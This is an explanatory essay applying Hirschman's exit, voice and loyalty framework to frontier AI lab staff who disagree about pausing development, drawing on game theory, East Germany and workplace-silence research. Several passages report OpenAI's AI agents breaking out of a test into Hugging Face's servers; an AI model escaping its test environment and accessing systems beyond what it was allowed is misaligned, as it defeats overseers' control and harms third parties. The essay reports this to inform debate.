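# Exit, voice and loyalty among AI staff who disagree with their organizations about pausing

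## What are staff disagreeing about when they disagree about pausing?

The economist Albert Hirschman used the terms exit, voice and loyalty in a 1970 book to describe how people respond when an organization they belong to or depend on gets worse. Exit means leaving, or credibly threatening to leave. Voice is any attempt to change the organization by speaking, from a quiet word with a manager to a public letter, and people can use it before or after they leave. Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit. For example, a regular at a café where the coffee has gotten worse can switch to another café (exit) or tell the owner (voice). If she is fond of the place, she will probably keep coming for a while, and she may complain or, like many loyal people, stay silent.

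People who work on artificial intelligence face the same choice, whether at nonprofits concerned with AI safety or at frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Many of them believe that AI could cure diseases and raise living standards but could also end in catastrophe, and they disagree about how fast anyone should build it. They also use "pause" to mean several different things, so two colleagues can argue for some time before noticing that they are talking about different decisions.

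### What people call a pause

A pause can apply to any stage of a model's development and to one company or many, and it can start immediately or only when some condition is met. The first stage is pretraining, which is long and expensive and trains the model on a vast amount of text and other data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Staff test the model, and the company releases it or keeps it in house.

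The smallest kind of pause is a delay to one training run. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The delay was to last six weeks or more, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway, which an outsider cannot determine from the announcement.

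A company can also finish a model and hold back its release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the example of Claude Mythos, a then-unreleased Anthropic model that found security flaws nobody had noticed in almost two decades. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it does not necessarily slow the lab, whose researchers can use the model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a separate measure for that problem, in which Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger models.

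Other pauses are promised in advance and take effect only if a condition is met. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recounts that AI companies have published safety frameworks since September 2023. These policies specify which safeguards are needed for which dangerous capabilities, and some include a promise to stop if the safeguards are not ready. Staff who support such a promise can still disagree about whether its condition has been met. In August, Sanders (2026), a US senator, told three chief executives that it had. Companies can also change the promise. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks.

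A unilateral pause is a stop by one company, whatever its competitors do. It can be as short as a delayed training run. OpenAI made another short pause in July 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced it to pause training. The company's own AI agents had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Longer unilateral pauses draw the most objections. Anthropic has argued that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the public deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

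In a coordinated pause, several companies or countries stop under shared terms, and each can check that the others comply. According to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to explicitly call for such a mechanism on 4 June 2026. Coordination removes most of the advantage a competitor would gain from another's pause, but it requires inspections. In the United States it also raises antitrust questions, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

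Pacing is a looser term than pausing. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) defines it as slowing capability gains enough for safety work to keep up, and says it "does not mean halting model training." His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with continuing access inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking unilaterally.

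A security engineer at a lab might fear that a foreign intelligence service could steal the next model, and want the training run delayed until defenses improve. She might also want the current model released on schedule, because it finds software flaws and she thinks defenders need it. She might sign a letter for a coordinated pause with inspections but argue against her company stopping alone for a year. Her manager would learn almost nothing about which decision she might contest by asking whether she "supports a pause." Amodei has expressed a similar mix of views. In the November essay that announced Anthropic's delay, he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable."

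### Who decides, and who knows

The chief executive and the heads of research ordinarily set the pace by choosing what to train, how much computing power to give it and when to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Company leadership briefs that committee on major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, so the committee depends on the people it oversees for much of its information.

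Anthropic's board has a formal say in particular cases. For example, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 safety framework, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their main power is to elect a majority of the board. Shareholders matter where one of them has control. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls most of its shareholder votes, so its directors have little room to overrule him.

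Directors and trustees mostly see summaries. The staff who run training see how fast capabilities are rising, those who test models know which results were borderline, and security engineers know where the defenses are weak. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) collects comments by people who signed a staff letter in July 2026, and some of them reflect this knowledge. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big training gains were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder.

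Executives, though, also know about the risks that worry their engineers. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports a post by Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, saying that more senior employees are more concerned. A dissenter who knows something the leadership doesn't can change a decision by telling them, but one who has the same facts and weighs the competition differently has to persuade or pressure them.

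### Four positions

Some staff want to slow down now. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and he says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If he is right about both, more time would be very valuable. Amodei argues in his September essay that today's models are capable enough to misbehave in instructive ways, so another year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Staff can also favor slowing down now without asking their own employer to go first. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wants a coordinated slowdown because he sees no single company or country willing to stop by itself.

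A larger and looser group wants to prepare the means to slow down later. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter, sets out this position. Its signers, 1,171 in one early count and more than 1,300 by September, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed while saying that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the wording was too soft, and compared the signers to engineers who leave a bridge open while they disagree about how likely it is to collapse. A signer also gives up little today by supporting an option for later, so a signature is weak evidence of what that person would give up when the time came.

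The case for continuing rests on who would lead otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave an illustrative example in which things have an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company moves quickly, and 60 percent if a less careful one does. A careful company that stops alone then lowers the odds by 20 points. This assumes that the company really is the more careful one, which every lab is inclined to believe of itself, and that its stopping would not change how the others behave. If a pause by the leader eased the race enough to raise the rival's odds from 60 percent to above 80, stopping would be better. Amodei concedes in the November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues there who understood the danger but were still "locked in a race to get there first."

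Others think a pause would be harmful or unnecessary. One argument is that people die when progress is delayed, and Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Axios lists the economic stakes, with about a third of American wealth in stocks tied to AI, and the fear that US restraint would give China the lead. Some opponents expect any international system for slowing AI to become tyrannical. Even an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, posting as viemccoy, promised to fight a permanent pause and endless bureaucratic hurdles. Whether a pause seems unnecessary also depends on the date. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks that worried them, but he now thinks it makes sense in 2026.

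Which of these views counts as dissent depends on the employer. At a company racing to release its next model, the dissenter is the researcher who wants to wait. At Anthropic in December 2026, it could equally be the engineer who thinks a six-week delay gives up the company's lead for no benefit. At a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, it is the analyst who thinks a halt would do harm. The public record probably undercounts people who want to go faster, because someone who leaves an employer for being too cautious has no danger to warn the public about and can join a faster competitor.

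### How to tell whether dissent mattered

The test for each case has two parts. Did a decision about pace (whether to train, release, delay, stop or speed up) change? Would it have changed if nobody had objected?

Statements of support do not pass the first part. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within about a day. Nolan reports that on 28 August, a month later, OpenAI began training a model it described to reporters as significantly more powerful than any it had released. OpenAI broke no promise, since the signers had asked only for tools, but its endorsement did not stop it from starting the run.

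The second part is harder, because dissent and other pressures tend to arrive together. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to mounting concern among staff. In OpenAI's case, the breach at Hugging Face is a better explanation. Altman gave it as the reason, and the day after the letter came out, Mowshowitz was already referring to a podcast in which Altman had described a halt. The same caution applies to Amodei's September essay, which appeared days after an employee quit, according to a New York Times passage excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). The only two reasons Amodei gives for his change of mind are faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face breach.

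Good evidence that a staff objection influenced a decision would be a decision-maker's statement that it was a reason, or a reversal when little else had changed. The fact that a reversal followed an objection is weak evidence by itself. Outsiders can also underestimate staff influence, because executives may drop a plan when they expect valued researchers to leave over it, and outsiders then never learn that the plan existed.

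### Main events, 2020 to December 2026

- December 2020: Dario Amodei and other senior staff leave OpenAI; they go on to found Anthropic.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first safety framework, with a conditional pause.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, then reinstates him after most staff threaten to leave.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resign.
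- 4 June 2024: Current and former lab employees publish *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic issues a third version of its framework, without the earlier pledge to pause.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 28 July 2026: Frontier lab employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 7 September 2026: Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.
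- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for slower progress in AI capabilities.
- 9 October 2026: OpenAI confirms firing three safety researchers, as Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei discloses the delay to Anthropic's next training run.

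## When does the option to leave strengthen protest, and when does it weaken it?

Hirschman's 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, starts from the observation that every organization slips from time to time, often by accident, and that somebody has to alert its managers before the damage becomes permanent. Customers can do this by leaving, which costs the firm money, or by complaining, which also tells the managers what went wrong. Economists had mostly trusted leaving and political scientists complaining, and Hirschman wanted to know when one interferes with the other.

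### Why the people who care most may leave first

Hirschman's leading example was the Nigerian railways. In the 1960s they were losing freight to trucks, including peanuts grown some 800 miles from the ports, which should have been ideal cargo for a train. This competition didn't force the railways to improve, contrary to what an economist would have expected. The state covered the losses, so the managers had little to fear when customers left. The shippers who would have complained most loudly were also the first to switch to trucks. Without trucks, they would have had to fight for better trains. He concluded that some competition can be worse than none if the organization can survive losing customers, because its most troublesome critics are among those who leave.

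Hirschman saw the same thing in public schools. When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, so the school loses the parents who would have pressed hardest for improvement. A price increase first drives out the customers who barely thought the product worth buying, but a fall in quality can first drive out those who valued it most, provided that something better is available at a higher price. They are the ones willing to pay the difference. Safety researchers at frontier labs are in a similar position. A nonprofit would probably pay them much less, and those most likely to accept the cut are the ones who care most about safety.

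Loyalty slows this loss of members and gives members a reason to look harder for ways to be heard. But Hirschman did not think they should rule out leaving. He thought a threat to leave could be especially effective from a loyal member, who would clearly rather stay and has put up with a lot before making it.

The part of Hirschman's book that best fits AI staff is about harms people can't escape by leaving. A driver who sells a bad car is rid of it, but a parent who takes her child out of a bad public school still lives among the people it educates. Hirschman argued that in such cases a member still cares what the organization does after she leaves, so she has to consider whether leaving will make it worse. She may stay to keep the worst from happening, a reason that seems stronger as the organization deteriorates, or she may leave and fight it from outside. A researcher who resigns because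 she thinks her lab's next model could kill everyone is in as much danger as before. Resigning does free her from taking part, and it may let her speak more freely or deprive the lab of useful work.

Brian Barry, a political theorist who reviewed Hirschman's book in 1974, thought loyalty explained too little. If people stay when the theory says they should go, calling them loyal only labels their behavior without explaining it. He also thought Hirschman had treated two decisions as one. According to Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Barry argued that a member decides whether to leave and, if she stays, whether to speak or keep silent. She may then keep silent without any special attachment to the organization, for example because she can't afford to leave and expects her manager to ignore her.

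### A game between a researcher and a lab

Clark and his coauthors, all political scientists, turned Hirschman's idea into a game between a citizen and a government that has taken something from her. The same game fits a researcher and a lab. Suppose a lab promised three months of outside testing before training its next model, then canceled the testing. In the game, the lab gains 1 from canceling and the researcher loses 1, each on their own scale. The two scales need not match, because neither player compares payoffs with the other's.

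The researcher moves first. She can leave, object, or stay and say nothing. The paper calls this last option loyalty, but it implies no attachment and is what Barry called silence. If she objects, the lab either restores the testing or refuses. If it refuses, she either leaves or stays.

The outcome depends on three quantities. *E* is what leaving is worth to her, if staying and putting up with the cancellation is worth 0. *c* is what she loses by objecting, including her time and perhaps her manager's goodwill. *L* is what the lab gains from keeping her. The payoffs below come from the paper, but the numbers are invented, with *E* = 0.4, *c* = 0.2 and *L* = 1.5.

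| What happens | Researcher's payoff | Lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* = 0.4 | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + *L* = 2.5 |
| She objects and the lab restores the testing | 1 − *c* = 0.8 | *L* = 1.5 |
| She objects, the lab refuses, she leaves | *E* − *c* = 0.2 | 1 |
| She objects, the lab refuses, she stays | −*c* = −0.2 | 1 + *L* = 2.5 |

We can solve the game by starting with the researcher's last decision. Once the lab has refused, she can't recover what she lost by objecting, so she leaves if *E* is above 0 and stays otherwise. The lab can predict this. If it knows she will stay, refusing earns it 1 + *L* and giving way earns it *L*, so it refuses. If it knows she will leave after a refusal, refusing earns it 1 and giving way still earns it *L*, so it gives way only if *L* is greater than 1, that is, if keeping her is worth more to it than skipping the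 tests.

So voice works when the member has a credible exit and the leader depends on her. Both conditions hold in the table. The researcher expects the lab to give way, so objecting is worth 0.8 to her, more than leaving or keeping quiet. She objects, and the lab restores the testing.

Changing one number at a time changes the outcome. If *L* falls to 0.6, because the lab could easily replace her, the lab would rather lose her than restore the tests. She knows this, so she leaves without objecting. If *E* falls to −0.3 instead, perhaps because her visa depends on the job, the lab can ignore her even though it values her as much as before, and she stays and says nothing. If the lab punishes critics, *c* rises to 0.7. The lab would still give way if she objected, but objecting is now worth only 0.3 to her and leaving is worth 0.4, so she quietly leaves. By punishing critics, the lab has lost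 someone it would have made a concession to keep, and it ends up with 1 when it could have had 1.5.

An outsider who sees a researcher resign quietly therefore can't tell whether the lab would have agreed if she had asked. Silence among the remaining staff is just as hard to interpret, because they may be content or may see no point in speaking.

The game also shows that the option to leave strengthens the researcher's protest when leaving is good enough for the lab to believe she would do it, but bad enough that she would rather win the argument. If she has no exit worth taking, the lab ignores her. If her exit is very attractive (more precisely, if *E* is greater than 1 − *c*), she leaves without arguing, as the Nigerian shippers did.

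### Where the game fits badly

Hirschman thought people with nowhere else to go would have the most reason to protest, and some evidence supports him. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, studied tweets to major US airlines and found that customers complained more when service got worse, especially where one airline dominated. The two views can be reconciled, because a dominant airline probably earns more from each passenger and so has more to lose if an angry one drives or stays home. In the game's terms, *E* is small but above 0, and *L* is large.

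In their game, Clark and colleagues also define exit more broadly than most people would, to include staying but withdrawing effort. By that definition, a researcher who keeps her job but refuses to work on a training run has a credible exit, even if she could never afford to resign.

A bigger difference between Hirschman's account and the game is what the leader knows. Hirschman's managers have let problems develop by accident and would like to fix them, so a complaint can work just by informing them. In the game, the leader has taken the benefit on purpose and already knows that the member minds, so only the prospect of losing her matters. Both situations arise at AI companies, but someone who thinks the whole company is moving too fast is objecting to a deliberate choice, so the game describes her position better.

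A threat to leave is weaker when leaving wouldn't let the person escape the harm she objects to. Suppose the testing is worth 1 to the researcher, with 0.9 coming from making a catastrophe less likely and 0.1 from not having to take part in something she considers reckless. If she leaves, she recovers only the 0.1. If she also gives up pay and influence worth 0.3 to her, *E* is −0.2, and the lab can refuse her demand and expect her to stay. A colleague's threat to quit over long hours would be more credible, because he could escape them by changing jobs. This effect runs counter to Hirschman's point that those who care most leave first. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the researcher thinks she can do more about the danger somewhere else.

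Clark and colleagues also consider a longer game in which the leader first decides whether to take the member's benefit. A leader who depends on a member who could credibly leave doesn't take it, so that member never has to complain. As a result, the members with the most power are the least likely to be seen using it. Members object in vain only if they are mistaken about how much the leader needs them. If AI companies work at all like this, the disputes that reach the press overrepresent cases in which staff overestimated their leverage.

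### An illustration: when departures cost more than a pause

A simple rule shows how much leverage a threat to leave might provide. A lab that looks only at its own costs concedes only if the expected loss from departures exceeds the cost of pausing:

*n* × *p* × *d* > *K*

Here *n* is the number of people threatening to leave, *p* is the chance that each one follows through, *d* is the cost to the lab of losing one of them, and *K* is the cost of the pause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that *d* is $20 million in delays and hiring, *p* is 50 percent, and *K* is $600 million for a six-week delay to a training run.

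One researcher who threatens to resign is then an expected loss of $10 million, while the delay would cost $600 million, so the lab will let her leave. If 200 researchers make the same threat, the expected loss is $2 billion and the lab should delay the run. The break-even point is 60 researchers.

The advantage of a mass threat is probably larger than this multiplication suggests. A lab can replace one member of a team fairly easily because the others train the newcomer, but if the whole team leaves, nobody can train the replacements. People also find it easier to leave with their friends, particularly if a rival offers to hire all of them, as Microsoft did when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in November 2023. A joint threat also helps with a problem that Barry raised. Everyone who wants a safer lab benefits if someone else takes the risk of objecting, so each person is tempted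 to wait. If staff pledge to leave only once enough others have pledged too, nobody has to go first.

The size of the request matters as much as the number of people threatening to leave. Holding a release for two days to rerun one test might cost $8 million, and a single valued researcher could win that delay in a private conversation. A year-long unilateral pause might cost $50 billion, and winning it would take threats from 5,000 such researchers. Threats to leave should therefore win small delays fairly often but long unilateral pauses almost never.

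A pause can also drive away staff who want to go faster. If 200 people would threaten to leave over a refusal to pause and 150 others would threaten to leave over a pause, the lab should count only the difference of 50, which is below the break-even point. So a divided staff may have much less influence than a united staff of the same size, even if everyone on both sides is serious about leaving.

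Voice can still help staff once the threat of exit is strong enough. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006), voice is members' ability to take part in setting policy, and it earns them a share of what the organization saves by avoiding their exit. In the example of the 200 researchers, delaying the run costs the lab $600 million but avoids a $2 billion loss, for a net saving of $1.4 billion. Executives can offer staff who have no say in the decision just enough to keep them from leaving, perhaps a delay of two weeks instead of six, whereas staff who take part in it can bargain for more.

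### Who is left after the departures

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and 300 of them are seriously worried about its pace. In one year, a third of the worried staff leave and nobody else does. The lab fills the 100 vacancies, but worried people are less inclined to apply, so only 10 of the new hires share the concern. The lab still has 1,000 employees, of whom 210 are worried. If the same proportions hold the next year, the number falls to 147, about half the original figure, even though nobody has changed their mind.

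Resigning one by one also weakens the threat that the remaining staff can make. If 40 percent of the worried employees would join a threat to resign, that is 120 people at the start, twice the break-even point in the illustration above. The number falls to 84 after one year and 59 after two, just too few to make the lab delay its run. The people who resigned one by one could have won the delay if they had threatened to leave together at the start.

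These figures don't account for the good that people may do after leaving, which may be more than they did inside, for example if they advise a government. They also omit the colleagues who may become worried because of the departures. In the first year, 100 people left and 10 worried hires arrived, so if the departures persuade 90 of the 700 unworried employees, the number of worried staff does not fall. If they persuade more than 90, resignations strengthen the protest inside. Hirschman said little about this effect in his original argument, but took it up two decades later, after the fall of the Berlin Wall.

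### East Germany, where leaving set off protest

For most of its history, East Germany seemed to support the idea that exit weakens voice. More than 2.5 million people left before the government built the Wall in 1961, and in later years it pushed some of its best-known critics out to West Germany, where they could do it less harm. Then, in 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans left by that route. If exit weakens voice, protest at home should have declined, because the unhappiest people were leaving.

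Instead, protest grew. Demonstrators marched in Leipzig on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September 1989, as Lohmann recounts in a review of research on the revolution, and turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Wall fell. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman acknowledged that exit and voice, which he had treated mainly as alternatives, had worked together here to bring down the regime.

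There are two explanations for this, and they have different implications for a lab. Clark and colleagues emphasize leverage. In their account, the government had always needed its people to keep the economy running, but it could ignore them as long as they couldn't leave. Once the border opened, they could credibly threaten to leave, and the government began to take their protests seriously.

In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), Pfaff emphasizes that mass departures helped people coordinate. The departures showed those who were privately unhappy how many others felt the same way, and gave them a focus for protest. Some early marchers in Leipzig chanted that they wanted out, but others soon answered, "We're staying here," which the government had more reason to fear.

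In a 2003 article, Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration and protest across East German counties and found that protest rose with emigration up to a point and then fell. Departures signaled to those who remained that discontent was widespread, but too many broke up the circles of friends and colleagues through which people organize. So Hirschman's first view and his revision can both be right, at different levels of exit.

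East Germany is only one case, and people there had other reasons to protest in 1989, including signs that Soviet troops would not step in to save the government. Attempts to test Hirschman's ideas elsewhere have had mixed success. Dowding and colleagues (2000) reviewed three decades of work in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. They called the results "somewhat disappointing" and blamed this partly on researchers lumping together different kinds of exit and voice.

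The comparison with AI companies is also loose. Researchers at frontier labs usually have other job offers already, so a colleague's resignation gives them little new leverage. It could still help them coordinate if they hear about it and know why she left. But a lab, unlike the East German government, can replace the people who leave with people who don't share their objections.

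## What does research on dissent at work find about who speaks and who is heard?

Much of Hirschman's evidence concerned whole organizations, such as railways and schools. In the 1980s, psychologists began asking individual employees what they did when their jobs got worse, and added a fourth response, neglect, to his three. Neglect means staying in the job but putting less into it, for example by coming in late, making more mistakes or doing personal business on company time. A researcher who thinks her lab is reckless might stop trying very hard without resigning or objecting. Clark and colleagues would call that exit, but her manager may take much longer to notice it than a resignation.

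### Who speaks up

Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, proposed that how people respond to problems at work depends on how satisfied they were beforehand, how much they have invested in the job (such as years of service, friends at work and pension rights they would lose), and how good their alternatives are. They used "loyalty" mostly to mean waiting patiently for things to improve, which looks much like silence to a manager.

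The researchers tested the model by mailing a questionnaire to 864 union members at a communications company, of whom 473 replied. Together the three factors explained about 34 percent of the variation in exit, but only 8 percent of the variation in voice and less than 3 percent in neglect. The figure for exit is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted thinking about quitting as exit, and unhappy people can be expected to think about quitting.

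The best predictor of voice in the survey was having good alternatives, which fits the idea that people object more confidently when they can credibly leave. An experiment by the same team casts some doubt on this. Eighty students worked in a mock newsroom where the task kept getting harder and the supervisor's reviews harsher. On questionnaires, those who could switch to a well-paid alternative task said they were slightly more inclined to complain. Each student then had to send the supervisor one of four memos. Of the 40 students with a good alternative, 16 asked to transfer and 11 asked for changes, compared with 8 and 12 of the 40 with a poor alternative. A better alternative therefore made students more likely to leave but no more likely to complain. The groups were small, and students who wanted to do both had to pick one.

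Roberts (2004), in *Personality and Work Situational Predictors of Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, describes a meta-analysis of five studies that supported the model fairly consistently, though two of the model's developers conducted it. She also suggests that one reason voice is so hard to predict is that the questionnaires lump different behaviors together. In 1999, Mariët Hagedoorn and colleagues separated considerate voice, such as looking with a supervisor for a solution that suits everybody, from aggressive voice, which means trying to win the argument. Satisfied employees reported somewhat more considerate voice (a correlation of 0.17) and less aggressive voice (−0.30), so a scale that combines the two could easily show no effect of satisfaction.

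Temperament seems to matter too. In Roberts's own survey of 156 professionals, personality predicted both kinds of voice better than circumstances did, while circumstances better predicted exit. If this is true of AI companies, the people who object at meetings may be the most outspoken employees, not necessarily the most worried.

Some research supports Hirschman's view that attachment encourages people to speak. Hoffmann (2006), in *Exit and Voice*, studied workers in coal mining, taxi driving and organic food distribution, and found that the more loyal ones were more likely to raise their problems. *The Impact of Psychological Contract Violations on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1999), a survey of more than 800 managers, found more voice, but also more exit and neglect, among those who felt their employer had broken its promises. Staff who joined a lab because of its safety commitments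 might react similarly when it drops one, but the survey covered only promises about the managers' own jobs.

Withey and Cooper, who studied graduate students and accountants in 1989, thought voice was hard to predict for another reason. According to Saunders (1992), they pointed out that someone deciding whether to speak has to guess how the listener will respond. An employee can resign without anyone's cooperation, but a complaint depends on the person who receives it, usually her boss.

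### Why people keep quiet

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 34 (85 percent) remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise something important with a boss. One occasion was enough to count, so the figure shows that the experience is common but not how often it happens. All 40 were also part-time business students in New York who had volunteered for a study of when people speak up, so they may have had more to say on the subject than most.

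The issue they most often kept quiet about was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 percent mentioned, followed by problems with how the organization worked, at 35 percent. About a quarter said they could speak only to certain people or about certain things. Most of this group could raise problems with a particular task or project but not wider concerns about the organization. The concern that an organization is moving too fast is one of these wider concerns.

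In research on employee silence by Frances Milliken and Elizabeth Morrison of NYU Stern, the reason employees gave most often for not speaking up was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, which could damage relationships they valued. The third most common was that speaking up would make no difference. These reasons call for different remedies, because a promise not to punish critics may reassure someone who is afraid but does nothing for someone who thinks speaking up won't change anything.

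Two of the interviewers, Morrison and Milliken, had already proposed in *Sounds of Silence* that a whole workforce falls silent because its managers fear bad news and believe, often without saying so, that employees are out for themselves, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers ask for few opinions and dismiss the ones they get as resistance to change. Their staff conclude that speaking up is risky or useless, and the managers take this silence for agreement.

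Staff can be wrong about how risky it is to speak up. Suppose an engineer criticizes a launch date and a month later doesn't get the promotion she expected. Her colleagues may decide that she was passed over because of the criticism, even if the other candidate was better, and more people will probably hear their version than the real reason. Morrison and Milliken expect such beliefs to spread most easily where people are alike, work closely together and stay for a long time. A small, tight-knit research team would then be a good place to share worries, but its members would also be prone to exaggerate the danger of speaking up. This account is a theory, and the 40 interviews illustrate it but don't test it.

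In four studies published in 2011, James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified five beliefs that lead people to censor themselves at work: the boss is attached to the status quo and will take criticism personally, you need solid data or a solution before you speak, you shouldn't go over your boss's head, you shouldn't embarrass the boss in public, and speaking up harms your career. People who held these beliefs more strongly were more often silent, even after the researchers accounted for other features of the person and the workplace. People seem to carry such beliefs from one job to the next without checking whether they are true of the current boss. A new manager who welcomes criticism may therefore hear little of it for some time.

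The belief that people need solid data before they speak up is especially awkward in AI safety. A researcher may have good reason to fear what the next model could do but be unable to demonstrate it until the model is trained. If she waits for proof, she will be too late to influence the decision whether to train it.

People also keep quiet because they feel powerless. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan that point to this: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in a wide range of industries. The experiment is useful because surveys alone can't show whether feeling powerless causes silence or whether never speaking up makes people feel powerless.

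### How managers judge the people who speak

Fear of a bad reaction is sometimes justified. Ethan Burris's 2012 paper *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* compared employees who spoke up to challenge existing practices with those who spoke up to support them. In a field study and two experiments, managers rated the challengers as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas. Managers also saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening, which accounted for much of the difference.

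So people who urge a company to continue with its plans have an advantage over those who want to change them, even if their arguments are equally good. This disadvantages a researcher who asks for a delay when the lab is rushing toward a release, but also an engineer who calls a delay a waste of time when the chief executive has just announced it. In both cases, managers hear more agreement than there is, partly because they reward it.

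Burris's results suggest that managers use loyalty to decide whom to listen to, a role for loyalty that Hirschman's theory leaves out. A researcher who has spent years building a lab's models can probably criticize its pace in ways that would sound hostile from a new hire, but she may lose some of her managers' goodwill each time she objects.

### What unions add

Everyone described so far speaks alone. The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984) that a union gives workers a collective voice, which makes them less likely to quit. A union member can take a grievance through a formal procedure with a representative, and the contract makes it harder for her employer to punish her. Freeman and Medoff found that unionized workers quit less than similar non-union workers, even when their pay was the same.

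They also pointed out that an employer who learns only from resignations learns what its most mobile workers want, and those workers are often young, with few ties to the job. A union has to represent its typical members, including those who would find it hard to leave. At an AI lab, a famous researcher with five job offers can get her views heard by hinting that she might leave, while an engineer whose visa depends on her job can't. A collective voice would give the engineer's views more weight.

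Union members quit less, but later researchers have questioned how much of this is due to voice. Members may stay because they would lose benefits and seniority by leaving, rather than because they are better heard. They also tend to report lower job satisfaction, which Freeman and Medoff explained by suggesting that unions encourage people to express discontent. But when Alex Bryson, Lorenzo Cappellari and Claudio Lucifora examined British data in 2004 and allowed for differences in who joins, the gap in satisfaction disappeared. This suggests that the gap exists because unhappy workers are more likely to join unions, rather than because unions make workers unhappy or more willing to admit it.

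Unions also bargain mainly about pay, hours and conditions, and seldom about which products a company makes or when it releases them. The studies of quitting therefore provide little evidence about whether a union could slow a training run.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers are usually people who believe they have found wrongdoing or danger and tell someone who may be able to stop it. A 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples, totaling 18,781 people, to study who does this. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report it than to whether they actually did, so surveys that ask people to imagine a scandal are a poor guide to what they will do in one. Retaliation seemed to depend mostly on the circumstances in which people reported, rather than on who they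 were.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied fewer people in more detail. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organization that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent up to three hours on each case gathering interviews and news reports, and gave a range where the record was unclear.

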